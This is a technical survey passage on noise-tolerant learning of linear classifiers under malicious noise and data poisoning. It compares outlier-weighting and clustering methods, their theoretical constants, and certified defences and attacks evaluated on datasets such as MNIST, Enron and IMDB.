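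In step 2, ξ is an upper bound on the corrupted share of the sample. It is set to twice η₀ because the adversary may, by chance, get to corrupt more examples than expected. The variance limit σ̄² is based on two contributions to the average of (w·x)². The spread of a cluster adds at most 1/d, and the distance of its centre from the origin adds at most r². Shen doubles the sum of these bounds to allow for random variation in the clean sample. With these values, a weight of 1 for every clean point and 0 for every corrupted one satisfies all the conditions, so a solution exists.

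This is the soft outlier removal program from localisation, but Shen's learner runs it only once, on all the data. Checking a proposed set of weights is also simpler, because the variance limit applies in every direction and principal component analysis finds the direction with the largest variance.

### Why the weights limit the damage

Take any unit vector w. The corrupted points can pull in this direction by at most the sum of q(x)|w·x| over all of them. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most

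√(Σ q(x)) · √(Σ q(x)(w·x)²) ≤ √(ξN) · √(σ̄²N) = σ̄√ξ · N.

The first factor is at most √(ξN) because there are at most ξN corrupted points, each with a weight of at most 1. The second is at most √(σ̄²N) because the corrupted points cannot contribute more than the total the program allows. The weighted linear sum norm of the corrupted points is therefore at most σ̄√ξ · N, whereas unweighted identical unit vectors reach ξN.

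Suppose there are a million features, each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.001 in every direction, and r = 0.01. The variance limit σ̄² is then about 0.0002. If copies of one unit vector make up 1% of the sample, they add 0.01 to the variance at full weight, which is 50 times the limit. The program has to cut their average weight to about 2%, which reduces their pull from 0.01N to 0.0002N. An adversary that knows the program does better with fake points of length 0.14. These fit just under the variance limit at full weight, and their pull is 0.0014N, which equals the bound.

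The program may also reduce the weight of clean points, since nothing restricts the reductions to corrupted ones. A ρ-dense slab contains at least ρ(1 − ξ)N clean points, and the program removes at most ξN of weight in total. Even if all of that weight came from the clean points in a single slab, they would keep a total weight of at least (ρ − 2ξ)N.

From here the proof follows Talwar's argument for the plain hinge loss. Shen's condition for classifying every clean point in a ρ-dense slab correctly is

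¼γ(ρ − 2ξ) > σ̄√ξ.

If r is at most 2γ and γ is at least 1/√d, then σ̄ is at most 3.2γ. Dividing by γ removes both the margin and the dimension, leaving only a condition on ρ and ξ, so the noise tolerance is a constant.

### When weighting beats the plain hinge loss

The two Gaussian clusters used earlier for the plain hinge loss show the effect. Their centres are 10 standard deviations from the boundary, the margin is 5 standard deviations, and at ρ = 0.25 the error bound is 1.2%. The table gives the largest rate of inserted points that each analysis covers as the number of features grows, with these proportions fixed.

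| Features | Plain hinge loss | Weighted, Shen's condition | Weighted, without safety factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.62% | 0.024% | 0.36% |
| 1 million | 0.06% | 0.024% | 0.36% |
| 100 million | 0.006% | 0.024% | 0.36% |

The last column replaces the factor ¼ with ½, which the proof also allows. It also uses the true values of ξ and σ̄² instead of doubling them, which is reasonable for a very large sample. On these figures, weighting overtakes the plain hinge loss at about 7 million features with Shen's condition, or about 29,000 without the safety factors.

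With fewer features, the variance limit is too loose to catch harmful fakes. The bound σ̄√ξ is smaller than ξ only if ξ exceeds σ̄², which is 2% with 10,000 features. Copies of one unit vector that make up 1% of the sample add only 0.01 to the variance, so they can keep their full weight. Weighting does little harm in this case. If no fake is longer than 1, the simpler bound of ξN on their pull still applies, and without the safety factors the weighted method tolerates about 0.6% corruption, almost as much as the plain method.

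### The constants in the theorem

Shen's main theorem covers all log-concave clusters, including those with heavier tails than a Gaussian, and its numbers are much worse. It requires

γ ≥ 16 ln(2/ε)/√d, r ≤ 2γ, k ≤ 64 and η ≤ 2⁻³²,

and a sample of n = 2¹⁷ · d · ln⁴(8d/(εδ)) examples. The classifier then has an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

The noise rate in the theorem is stricter than the proof needs. Shen shows that the slabs in the sample have a density of at least 1/(4k). The slab around most points contains at least half of the cluster that the point belongs to. That cluster makes up only 1/k of the data, and sampling costs another factor of two. Shen also simplifies the condition on the noise rate to

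ρ ≥ 16 · (1/(γ√d) + r/γ + 1) · √η₀.

The term in brackets is below 4 under the theorem's assumptions, so it is enough that 1/(4k) ≥ 64√η₀, or

η₀ ≤ 2⁻¹⁶/k².

This gives 2⁻²⁸ for 64 clusters, or one example in 268 million, which is 16 times the rate in the theorem. For one cluster it gives 2⁻¹⁶, or one in 65,536, but a single cluster with a hard margin has only one label, so there is nothing to learn. The smallest interesting case is two clusters, with a limit of 2⁻¹⁸, or one in 262,144. Doubling the number of clusters halves the density of the slabs, and because the noise rate appears under a square root, the tolerated noise rate falls by a factor of four.

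The sample size is just as extreme. With 100 features and ε = δ = 0.1, the theorem requires about 2 × 10¹¹ examples, of which about 50 may be corrupted. At four bytes per number, the data would fill 85 terabytes.

One step of the proof also has a gap, which Li found and repaired. To show that the corrupted share of the sample is at most 2η₀, Shen uses a lemma that assumes η₀ is between 1/8 and 1/4, far above 2⁻³². When η₀ is as small as 2⁻³², the sample must be huge for the number of corrupted examples to stay reliably below twice its average. Li's repair requires at least (3/η₀) ln(1/δ) examples. At η₀ = 2⁻³² and δ = 0.1 that is about 30 billion, so the original sample size is already large enough in the example with 100 features.

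### What "constant" means here

A constant noise tolerance is a fixed positive number that works for every dimension and every target error, but it can be too small to be useful. For example, with a million training examples and a noise rate of 2⁻³², the chance that at least one example is corrupted is about 0.02%. A user could run linear programming as if the data were clean and add about 0.02% to the failure probability.

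Kearns and Li's method of training on many small batches, which assumes nothing about the clean data, also tolerates more noise than Shen's at ordinary problem sizes. With 100 features and a target error of 10%, it tolerates a noise rate of about 0.0125%, ignoring constants, which is over 500,000 times Shen's fixed rate of 2⁻³². Its tolerance is proportional to ε/d, the target error divided by the number of features, so at this target error Shen's rate is higher only with more than 50 million features.

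The algorithm may still work at higher noise rates. Shen made little effort to optimise the constants, and the two-cluster example shows how much a direct calculation can improve on them. However, Shen says that the approach cannot get close to a noise rate of 1/2. The theorem is valuable mainly for showing that, in principle, an efficient learner's tolerance for inserted points need not vanish as the margin shrinks or the target error falls, provided the data has both a margin and a few dense clusters.

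The margin requirement is a more serious obstacle than the noise rate, because better constants would not remove its dependence on ε. The margin must be at least 16 ln(2/ε) standard deviations of a cluster, which is 48 for a target error of 10% and 85 for 1%. Clusters this far apart would usually be easy to see in a plot of the data along the right direction.

### Classifiers that use only a few features

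A spam filter may need only 20 of a million possible words, so sample sizes proportional to d are wasteful. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* adapts Shen's method to true classifiers with at most s nonzero weights. The adapted method needs on the order of s² ln⁵ d examples, ignoring the dependence on ε and δ.

The variance limit has to change because even clean data exceeds it in a small sample. Suppose the sample has 1,000 clean points of length 1 in a million dimensions. In the direction of any one of these points, the average of (w·x)² is at least 1/1,000, although the true variance may be only 1/1,000,000. Under the current limit, the learner would have to treat every clean point as an outlier.

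Zeng and Shen therefore limit the variance only in directions that a sparse classifier could use. They restrict w to vectors of length at most 1 whose entries have absolute values that sum to at most √s, a bound that every unit vector with s nonzero entries satisfies. This set also contains some vectors that are not sparse, but it is convex, so the hinge loss is easy to minimise over it.

Finding the direction of largest variance in this set is NP-hard. The learner instead replaces the products w_i w_j with the entries of a positive semidefinite matrix H, whose diagonal sums to at most 1 and whose entries have absolute values that sum to at most s. Every allowed w gives such a matrix, so a bound that holds for all these matrices also holds for all allowed directions. Semidefinite programming can find the worst matrix efficiently.

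With s = 20, a million features and ε = δ = 0.1, the new sample size is more than 100 times smaller than Shen's, if the constants are similar. Zeng and Shen prove that even without noise, any learner needs on the order of s(ln(1/ε) + ln(d/s)) examples. They also cite evidence from a related problem that efficient noise-tolerant learners may need about s² examples.

Their theorem allows a noise rate η₀ of 2⁻²⁸ for up to 64 clusters, and they say that more careful constants would give 2⁻⁹/k² for k clusters, or about 0.05% for two. The proven rate is so small that it largely cancels the saving in examples. However sparse the classifier is, the proof needs at least (3/η₀) ln(1/δ) examples to control the corrupted share. That is about 1.9 billion examples when η₀ = 2⁻²⁸ and δ = 0.1.

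### Clustering first

If the clean data really falls into a few well-separated clusters, the learner can look for them directly. Adhikari and Zeng (2026), in *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers*, do this in place of soft outlier removal:

1. Group the points into clusters without looking at the labels, using a method by Diakonikolas, Kane, Lee and Pittas that withstands corrupted data.
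2. In each group, find the most common label and discard every example with a different one.
3. Minimise the hinge loss on the remaining examples, all with equal weight.

The clustering method may split a true cluster into several groups, but it loses at most 4.5% of the cluster's points, and the groups include few points from outside the cluster. At the noise rates the theorem allows, corrupted examples cannot outnumber uncorrupted ones in any group, so step 2 never picks the wrong label.

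A fake that survives step 2 has the correct label for its group. The proof writes its position as the cluster's centre plus a deviation from that centre. The centre pulls in the right direction, so only the deviation can do harm, and the clustering method guarantees that the variance of these deviations is small. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits their combined pull to Cσ√η · n, where σ is the largest standard deviation of a cluster in any direction and C is a constant. Unlike Shen's corresponding bound, this one does not depend on the distance r of the centres from the origin, so the clusters may lie anywhere the margin allows.

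This method handles nasty noise. Shen's proof assumes that the clean examples are independent draws from D, which is no longer true once an adversary has chosen some to delete. Adhikari and Zeng need only that the slabs stay dense after losing a small share of their points. Li argues that Shen's weights also work after deletion, at a somewhat lower noise rate, because removing clean points can only lower the variance. Li adds that this extension has been checked less than the main results.

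The method also covers more than two classes. The classifier has a weight vector for each class and picks the class with the highest score, and an extended hinge loss charges an example when the correct class does not beat every other class by a wide enough gap. For K classes, the theorem allows a noise rate of

η ≤ 1/(2¹²K²).

For two classes that is 2⁻¹⁴, or one example in 16,384, so a sample of a million may contain up to 61 corrupted examples. For ten classes it is one in about 410,000. The clustering step alone would tolerate much more, at least 0.3% for two classes. The stricter limit comes from the hinge-loss step, where the analysis again depends on the square root of the noise rate. Adhikari and Zeng leave open whether a tolerance of order 1/K is possible.

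The theorem also covers clusters that are not log-concave, including heavy-tailed ones, provided their variance is bounded, but it then requires a larger margin. The proof for these clusters uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most a fraction 1/t² of points lie more than t standard deviations from the mean. Slabs that leave out only a fraction ε of the points therefore need a thickness that grows like 1/√ε, compared with ln(1/ε) for log-concave clusters. The table gives the required distance between the clean points and the boundary for two classes, in standard deviations of a cluster.

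| Target error | Shen | Zeng and Shen | Adhikari and Zeng, log-concave | Adhikari and Zeng, bounded variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 | 26 | 23 | 25 |
| 1% | 85 | 45 | 36 | 80 |
| 0.1% | 122 | 63 | 49 | 253 |

(In the multiclass theorem the margin is a gap between scores, and the required gaps are 8σ(ln(K/ε) + 1) and 8σ√(K/ε). With two classes, the gap is up to √2 times the distance to the boundary, and the table allows for this.)

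The last two columns may understate the method's requirements. The margin must also exceed 4Cσ, and the clustering step requires the centres of any two clusters, even two with the same label, to be at least C²(σ₁ + σ₂)/√α apart, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the clusters' standard deviations and α is the smallest share of the data that a cluster may have. Adhikari and Zeng do not compute C.

They also require α to be at least 0.6/K. With two classes, every cluster must hold at least 30% of the data, so there can be at most three clusters. This excludes data in which spam and ordinary mail each fall into several kinds. The sample size is of order K²(d ln d + ln(K/(εδ))) for both kinds of cluster. With two classes and 10,000 features, that is about 370,000 examples if the unknown constant is 1.

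### How the weighting can go wrong

Soft outlier removal ignores labels and cannot tell an unusual group of honest messages from an attack. Suppose a user with 10,000 features believes that all the cluster centres lie within 0.1 of the origin, but 10% of the mail consists of newsletters centred at a distance of 1. The newsletters add about 0.1 to the variance in their direction, and the limit is 0.02. Any solution must therefore reduce their average weight to about 20%, which removes 8% of the total weight. If ξ is below 8%, the program has no solution, and the user at least learns that something is wrong. If ξ is higher, the program can remove most of the newsletters' weight, and the classifier may then misclassify them.

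The guarantee does not support choosing a high η₀ as a precaution, although Shen remarks that a constant such as 1/4 would work. The guarantee requires ρ to be greater than 4η₀, and no density is high enough when η₀ = 1/4. At that value, the program only has to keep half of the total weight. If half the mail is spam, the program may give every spam message a weight of zero, and a classifier with an offset can then reach zero loss on the rest by labelling everything as ordinary mail.

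The learner can avoid choosing η₀ by finding the weights with the largest total among those that satisfy the variance limit, which is still a linear program. The ideal weights, 1 for clean points and 0 for corrupted ones, satisfy the limit, so the largest total is at least the number of clean points. The proof then holds with ξ equal to the true corrupted share of the sample. The learner still needs a reliable value for r, and the true share must still be small enough to satisfy Shen's condition.

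Setting η₀ too low in the original program is dangerous in a different way. If the corrupted points are extreme outliers and their share exceeds ξ, the program may have no solution, so the user learns that something is wrong. If they sit among the uncorrupted points with the wrong labels, the variance looks normal and the program keeps them all. The learner then returns a classifier with no sign that the guarantee no longer applies.

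There is also no warning when the margin is below the required size. Solving Shen's margin condition for ε gives the smallest error the theorem can certify, 2e^(−γ√d/16), which Li calls an error floor. For a margin of 20 standard deviations, this floor is 57%, worse than random guessing, and more data does not lower it. Shen believes that running the algorithm inside a localisation scheme, with a fixed target error in each round, would reduce the required margin to order 1/√d, but has not proved this.

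With the plain hinge loss, a user can count clean points inside the margin as corrupted. A noise rate of 2⁻³² leaves almost no room for this, since one such point in four billion reaches the limit. Log-concave clusters often have tails that extend indefinitely, so we should expect a few points inside the margin. Shen's second theorem therefore requires the cluster centres to be far enough from the boundary that, with high probability, every clean point in the sample lies outside the margin. The required distance is at least 64 ln²(d/(εδ)) standard deviations, or about 5,400 for 100 features and ε = δ = 0.1.

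## How much corruption the reweighting method can withstand

Shen's theorem for the weighted hinge loss allows a noise rate of only 2⁻³² and requires a margin that grows with ln(1/ε). Shen says that "inherent limitations of our approach" keep the noise rate well below 1/2, but does not identify them. Li argues that both restrictions arise because the outlier filter measures only variance.

Better constants would raise the 2⁻³² considerably, but the square root in Shen's limit of σ̄√ξ · N on the corrupted points' pull is harder to remove. Independent draws from the clean distribution would have a pull of only about σ̄ξ · N, ten times less at ξ = 1%. Shen suggests the gap arises because the program limits the variance instead of the pull itself, which Shen saw no efficient way to limit.

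### What moments can detect

The k-th moment of the data in a direction w is the average of (w·x)^k. For centred data, the second moment is the variance. Higher moments depend more on distant points. A point ten standard deviations from the mean adds 100 times as much to the second moment as a point one standard deviation away, and 10,000 times as much to the fourth.

Suppose a filter checks only the moments up to an even degree 2t. The Christoffel function, a classical quantity, gives the most probability that can lie at a distance c without changing those moments. For a Gaussian and a distance of ten standard deviations, it is 0.99% at degree 2, 0.02% at degree 4 and 0.0006% at degree 6. Statisticians already use this function to find outliers by flagging points where it is small. Li instead uses it to find where an adversary can hide corruption.

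### Fakes inside distant clusters

In Li's main example, the adversary puts fake points where honest ones already are. There are 10,000 training points with η = 1%, and every cluster has a standard deviation of σ in each direction. Most honest points are near the origin, but two small honest clusters of 100 points each lie on opposite sides of it, at a distance of σ/√η = 10σ. The adversary adds 50 fakes to each small cluster, drawn from the same distribution as the honest points there. The table shows what each group contributes in the direction of the small clusters, ignoring the spread within them.

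| Group | Points | Added to the variance | Added to the fourth moment | Largest possible pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, near the origin | 9,700 | about σ² | about 3σ⁴ | about 7,700σ |
| Honest, distant | 200 | 2σ² | 200σ⁴ | 2,000σ |
| Fake, distant | 100 | σ² | 100σ⁴ | 1,000σ |

In general, ηn fakes at distance σ/√η add η · σ²/η = σ² to the variance, however small η is. Their total pull is ηn · σ/√η = √η · nσ. The same 100 fakes near the origin would have a total pull of only about 80σ.

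The fake points raise the total variance from about 3σ² to 4σ². Shen's program allows at least twice the clean variance, so it can leave every point at full weight. Under a stricter limit, the program would have to reduce the weight of distant points, but it could not distinguish the fakes, because it does not use labels and the fakes' positions are distributed like those of the clean points around them.

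Suppose the program may remove a total weight of 200, twice the number of fakes, and takes all of it from the distant clusters. The 300 points there keep a total weight of 100. A third of them are fake, so the fakes keep a total weight of about 33 on average, which gives them a pull of about 333σ. Li proves that every variance-based weighting that ignores labels and can remove at most 2ηn of weight leaves an average pull of this order, √η · nσ. The result has to be an average over the adversary's random choices, since a weighting could remove exactly the fakes by luck.

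A large pull need not cause mistakes, and the theorem does not bound the classifier's error. Suppose the correct label depends only on which side of the origin a point lies, and all the fakes have the wrong label. Clean points outnumber fakes two to one in each distant cluster, so the total hinge loss keeps falling until the clean points there reach a score of about 1. By then the classifier labels every clean point correctly.

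### Does the fourth moment expose the fakes?

The fakes add η · (σ/√η)⁴ = σ⁴/η to the fourth moment, which is 100σ⁴ here. If no honest points were that far out, the fourth moment would be over 30 times its clean value of about 3σ⁴, and the filter would have to reduce the fakes' weight. Li concludes that a fourth-moment filter succeeds on the example where a variance filter fails.

This conclusion does not hold for the example as constructed, because the honest distant points alone add 200σ⁴ to the fourth moment. The fourth moment shows that all 300 distant points are unusual, but not which are fake. If the limit is a fixed multiple of σ⁴ and η is small enough, the filter must either remove nearly all of the distant clusters, including the honest points, or report that no solution exists.

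The example also contradicts a lemma that the higher-degree algorithm relies on. The lemma bounds the clean data's fourth moment by a fixed constant times the square of its variance. In the example, the ratio of these two quantities is at least (2σ⁴/η)/(3σ²)² = 2/(9η), which grows without limit as η shrinks. The lemma can be repaired by letting the constant depend on the number of clusters. But Li and Shen both assume that all clusters are equally common, so clusters with a share of η each require about 1/η clusters in total. At Shen's noise rate that is over four billion clusters, while Shen's theorem allows at most 64.

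The argument for higher moments is stronger when there are few clusters. A single group of fake points at 10σ can then pass a loose variance limit but fail a fourth-moment test. A stricter variance limit might also catch the group, so the example does not prove that variance filters are limited to √η on such data.

### Filtering with higher moments

Li's algorithm follows the same steps as Shen's, but replaces the variance limit on the weights q(x) with a limit on a higher moment:

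(1/n) Σ q(x)(w·x)^(2t) ≤ (Ctσ̄)^(2t) for every unit vector w,

where C is a constant that Li does not compute. With t = 1 this is a variance limit again.

Principal component analysis finds the direction with the largest variance, but finding the direction with the largest fourth moment is computationally hard in general. The algorithm therefore requires a sum-of-squares certificate, which is a particular kind of proof that the limit holds in every direction. The limit minus the weighted moment must equal a sum of squares of polynomials in the coordinates of w, which guarantees that it is never negative. For example, a⁴ − 2a²b² + b⁴ is never negative because it equals (a² − b²)². Some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares, so this condition is stricter than necessary. However, it allows semidefinite programming to find the weights and the certificate together.

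The limit on the moment then gives a limit on the pull through Hölder's inequality, which generalises the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality in Shen's proof. With all sums over the corrupted points,

Σ q(x)|w·x| ≤ (Σ q(x))^(1 − 1/2t) · (Σ q(x)(w·x)^(2t))^(1/2t).

The first sum on the right is at most ηn, and the second is at most n(Ctσ̄)^(2t). The pull is therefore at most

Ctσ̄ · η^(1 − 1/2t) · n.

As t grows, the exponent of η rises from 1/2 towards 1, but the factor t grows too. This factor is needed because log-concave distributions can have exponential tails, whose high moments are very large. The table leaves out the common factor Cσ̄n.

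| t | Exponent of η | Power of η at η = 0.01 | Including the factor t | Including the factor t, at η = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0.032 | 0.063 | 0.000063 |
| 3 | 5/6 | 0.022 | 0.065 | 0.000030 |

At η = 0.01 the bound is lowest at t = 2, 37% lower than at t = 1. In general the best t is about ½ ln(1/η), so higher degrees help most when corruption is rare.

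The noise rate that the algorithm tolerates is, up to a constant factor, the smaller of

ρ/4 and (γρ/(Ctσ̄))^(2t/(2t−1)),

where ρ is the density of the slabs. If γρ/(Cσ̄) is 0.01, the second expression gives 0.01% for t = 1, 0.09% for t = 2 and 0.11% for t = 3, and higher degrees bring no further gain. The cap of ρ/4 arises because the filter may also remove weight from the honest points in a slab. Shen's proof guarantees a density of 1/8 for two clusters and 1/256 for 64, so the cap is about 3% or 0.1%. No degree brings the tolerance close to 1/2.

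The running time is n^(O(t)), and the number of examples needed grows as d raised to a power proportional to t. With d = 100 features, the matrix in the semidefinite program has 100 rows for t = 1, 5,050 for t = 2 and 171,700 for t = 3. The matrix for t = 3 has about 29 billion entries.

### Why a smaller error needs a larger margin

The proof for the hinge loss needs a dense slab around each clean point, except for a fraction ε of them. As ε shrinks, this requirement extends to points further from the centre of their cluster. In a Gaussian cluster, all but 1% of points lie within 2.6 standard deviations of the centre in any given direction, and all but one in a million lie within 4.9. With exponential tails, the distance grows like ln(1/ε).

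Li asks whether moments alone can prove that a slab so far out contains any data. The distribution that takes the values −√3, 0 and √3 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 has the same first five moments as a standard Gaussian. But it has no probability between 2 and 3, where the Gaussian has 2.1%. An argument that uses only the first four moments therefore cannot prove that this slab contains any data.

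The same construction, called Gauss quadrature, works at every degree. It gives a distribution on t + 1 points that matches the first 2t + 1 moments of a Gaussian, and its outermost points lie at most 2√(t + 1) standard deviations from the mean. Consider a slab that extends one standard deviation to each side of its centre. Proving that it contains data requires moments of degree at least 4 when its centre is 2.6 standard deviations from the mean, and at least 14 when its centre is 4.9 away. The required degree grows at least in proportion to ln(1/ε), and this also holds for distributions with exponential tails.

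The alternative is to make the slabs thick enough to reach back towards the centre of the cluster. Their half-width can be at most γ/2, so this requires a larger margin. According to Li, a smaller error therefore requires either a degree of order ln(1/ε), with a running time of n^(O(ln(1/ε))), or a margin of at least order √ln(1/ε)/√d. For exponential tails, the required margin is of order ln(1/ε)/√d, the same as in Shen's theorem. A user who cannot change the data would prefer the longer running time.

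However, the paper does not show that this option works. The slab centred at 4.9 standard deviations contains only about 0.005% of a Gaussian cluster, and no certificate can prove a higher density than the true one. At that density, the cap of ρ/4 limits the noise rate to about 0.001%. The theorem for the higher-degree algorithm also assumes the density of the slabs, so it does not show that a higher degree reduces the margin needed for that density.

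The argument also does not apply directly to Shen's proof, which derives the density of the slabs from log-concavity instead of moments. Log-concavity rules out the three-point distribution. Shen's margin grows because thin slabs in the tail of a cluster are nearly empty. Any proof that needs dense slabs around almost all points has this limitation, but this does not show that the weighted hinge loss fails when the margin is smaller.

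### Which methods the barriers cover

According to Li, the barriers apply only to methods that filter once and use no information about the clean distribution except its moments up to a fixed degree. Blanc's learner for a known distribution reaches error η + ε under nasty noise without a margin, though not efficiently, so the data itself imposes no such barrier. Other efficient algorithms may also do better. On Gaussian data, the first stage of the algorithm in *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* checks for excess variance and still reaches error of order η√log(1/η), because the variance and tails of the clean data are known in advance.

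The barriers also do not apply to localisation, because it filters the data again in each narrower band. Shen hopes to use localisation to reduce the margin to order 1/√d. Li gives a rough calculation in which about log log(1/η) rounds are enough, but does not prove the step that deals with the bias from restricting the data to a band.

Adhikari and Zeng's method, which clusters the data and then keeps only the majority label in each group, is not covered either, because it uses labels to remove points. In the example, its clustering step would drop the two distant clusters, because it drops any candidate group much smaller than the smallest cluster the theorem allows. For two classes the cut-off is about 29% of the data, and each distant cluster has 1.5%. If the method could isolate these clusters, it would discard the fake labels, since each cluster has 100 honest labels and 50 fake ones.

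The square root also lowers their noise tolerance, because fakes with the majority label can still lie about σ/√η from the centre of a large group, where their combined pull is the same as in Li's example. Adhikari and Zeng call this loss one of the main limitations of "second-order methods".

### What remains unproved

Li's slab argument treats one direction at a time, but the algorithm filters in all directions together. For t ≥ 2, nobody has extended the barrier to the full program. The distributions that leave a slab empty in one direction cannot simply be combined, because every point lies in the central slab for any direction perpendicular to it, so no distribution can avoid the central slab in every direction.

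There is also no proof that, when the tails are Gaussian, a degree of order (c/σ)² is enough to certify the true density of a slab at distance c up to a constant factor. Li reduces this to an estimate about orthogonal polynomials and works through most of the Gaussian case, but leaves the final constant open.

The higher-degree algorithm needs a sum-of-squares certificate for the clean data. Earlier work supplies one for clusters with Gaussian-like tails. For general log-concave clusters, Li outlines a proof but does not fully track the constants. Even if that proof were completed, the bound on the moments would have to grow with the number of clusters, which would lower the noise rate the algorithm tolerates.

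## Checking the guarantee for a given dataset or a single prediction

The theorems so far cover every dataset that meets certain conditions, so their bounds must allow for the worst such dataset. A user who already has data can compute a bound for that data, which may be much tighter. Most of these bounds concern the average error. If the attacker cares about one message, the user needs a guarantee for that single prediction, which is harder to get.

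### The worst attack on a known dataset

An early method of this kind comes from Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. It applies to a learner that discards outliers and then minimises the hinge loss on the remaining points. Suppose an attacker adds k fakes to n clean examples. For any weight vector w, let

U(w) = (average hinge loss of w on the clean data) + (k/n) · (largest hinge loss of w at any point that passes the filter).

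Whatever the attacker does, the learner's average loss on the clean data is at most U(w), because the learner's total loss cannot be higher than w's, as in the proof of the margin-only guarantee. For example, suppose w has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data and a loss of at most 2 at any point that passes the filter. If the attacker adds 3 fakes per 100 clean examples, the bound is 0.03 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.09, so the learner gets at most 9% of the clean training examples wrong.

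The margin-only guarantee is the special case in which w is the scaled true classifier and the filter passes every point of length at most 1. But any w gives a valid bound, so Steinhardt and colleagues search for a good one:

1. Find the point with the largest hinge loss under the current w among those that pass the filter.
2. Compute U(w) and keep the lowest value so far.
3. Add the point to a list of fakes, move w a small step in a direction that lowers U, and go back to step 1.

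After k rounds, the list is an actual attack. A theorem on online optimisation guarantees that with enough rounds, the training loss this attack causes comes close to the lowest U. That loss includes loss on the fakes, so the damage to clean data can be smaller than the bound.

Steinhardt and colleagues tested a filter with two rules. One discards points too far from their class average, and the other discards points too far from it along the line joining the two class averages. The filter knew the true averages, and its thresholds removed about 30% of the clean data. It worked well on two image datasets, MNIST-1-7 (13,007 handwritten digits with 784 features) and Dogfish (1,800 photographs with 2,048 features). With 30 fake examples per 100 clean ones, a noise rate of 23%, none of the attacks they tried pushed the error above 4%. The upper bounds on the error were 7% and 10%. On arbitrary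 clean data, no learner with fixed answers can guarantee an error below 30% at that noise rate.

Text was much more vulnerable. On IMDB, which has 25,000 reviews and 89,527 word features, adding 3 fakes per 100 clean examples raised the error from 12% to 23%. Most of the words are irrelevant to the label, so the attacker has many directions in which to place fakes without moving them far from the class average. The bound was also looser on text, partly because word counts must be whole numbers and finding the worst whole-number point is slow.

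These certificates are approximate because they assume that the error on fresh data is close to the error on the clean training examples, and that the classifier hardly changes when the filter discards some clean points. Computing them also requires the clean data, so a user can run the computation on trusted data when designing a system but not on a training set that may already contain fakes.

### When the attacker can move the filter

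A real filter has to estimate the class averages from the poisoned data. This let an attack with 30 fakes per 100 clean examples raise the error from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. The attack puts nearly all its fakes in one place. They pull the average of their class towards them and rotate the line between the two averages, so points far outside the original limits now pass the filter. With at most 5 fakes per 100 clean examples, both datasets remained safe.

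Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past five filters, all computed from the poisoned data. Two of the filters were the rules above. The other three discarded points with a high training loss, points far from their nearest neighbours, and points that did not fit a low-dimensional summary of the data. Each filter removed 5% of each class. Adding 3 fakes per 100 clean examples still raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron, a collection of about 4,100 emails, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. Older attacks failed against these filters, so a defence that stops older attacks may still offer little protection.

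Many of the filters fail because fakes in a tight cluster make each other look normal. A nearest-neighbour filter, for instance, passes any group of fakes that lie close enough together. Koh and colleagues prove that clustering doesn't limit the attacker if the points a filter passes form a convex set for each class. The attacker can then place all the fakes at just two locations, one per class, and still produce any classifier that the same number of fakes could produce if spread out. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

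Discarding points with a high loss does not solve the problem either, because the attacker can first choose a bad classifier as a decoy and then pick fakes that it fits well. Once the learner has moved to the decoy, the fakes have a low loss. A stronger penalty on the weights can also backfire, because it makes the learner less able to fit the few fakes without changing its answers elsewhere. Unlike these five filters, soft outlier removal comes with a theorem that limits the combined pull of whatever it keeps, but only if the clean data meets the theorem's conditions.

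### Which datasets are hard to poison

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran four leading attacks on linear classifiers without any filter. The table shows their results for support vector machines with 3 fake examples per 100 clean ones. Separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes. The table compares it with the standard deviation of scores within a class and with the range of scores the attacker can produce.

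| Dataset | Clean error | Increase after attack (points) | Separation / standard deviation | Separation / attacker's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

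A low clean error is no sign of safety. For Filtered Enron, Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of emails nearest the boundary, which nearly eliminated the clean error but left the data just as easy to poison. Adult, a census dataset, has a high clean error but resists attack. (Its two ratios come only from points that the clean classifier gets right.)

They also prove an upper bound on the error after the best possible attack. This bound amounts to U(w) with the attacker's whole range in place of the filter. Suppose w gives the two classes average scores of 1 and −1, a separation of 2. For MNIST 6–9, the attacker's range is 2/0.24, or about 8.3, and the second term of the bound is 0.03 × (1 + 8.3) = 28%, ten times the observed increase. For Enron, the second term exceeds 600%. The bound explains why Enron is more exposed than the digits, but it is too loose to certify either dataset.

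Suya and colleagues work out the exact best attack for a single feature with one Gaussian cluster per class, in a simplified model where the weight can only be 1 or −1. The attack places all the fake points at the two ends of the permitted range, with the wrong labels. If this reverses the sign of the weight, every prediction flips. With class averages four standard deviations apart, the error jumps from 2.3% to 97.7%. Greater separation makes the reversal harder to achieve but increases the error it causes.

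The evidence from real data is a correlation across seven datasets, and a dataset that resisted four attacks might not resist a fifth. Still, the results suggest narrowing the attacker's range as a practical step. Filtering Enron with the two class-average rules raised the last ratio in the table from 0.01 to 0.11, but the attack still increased the error from 3.2% to 28.8%.

### Exact certificates for small problems

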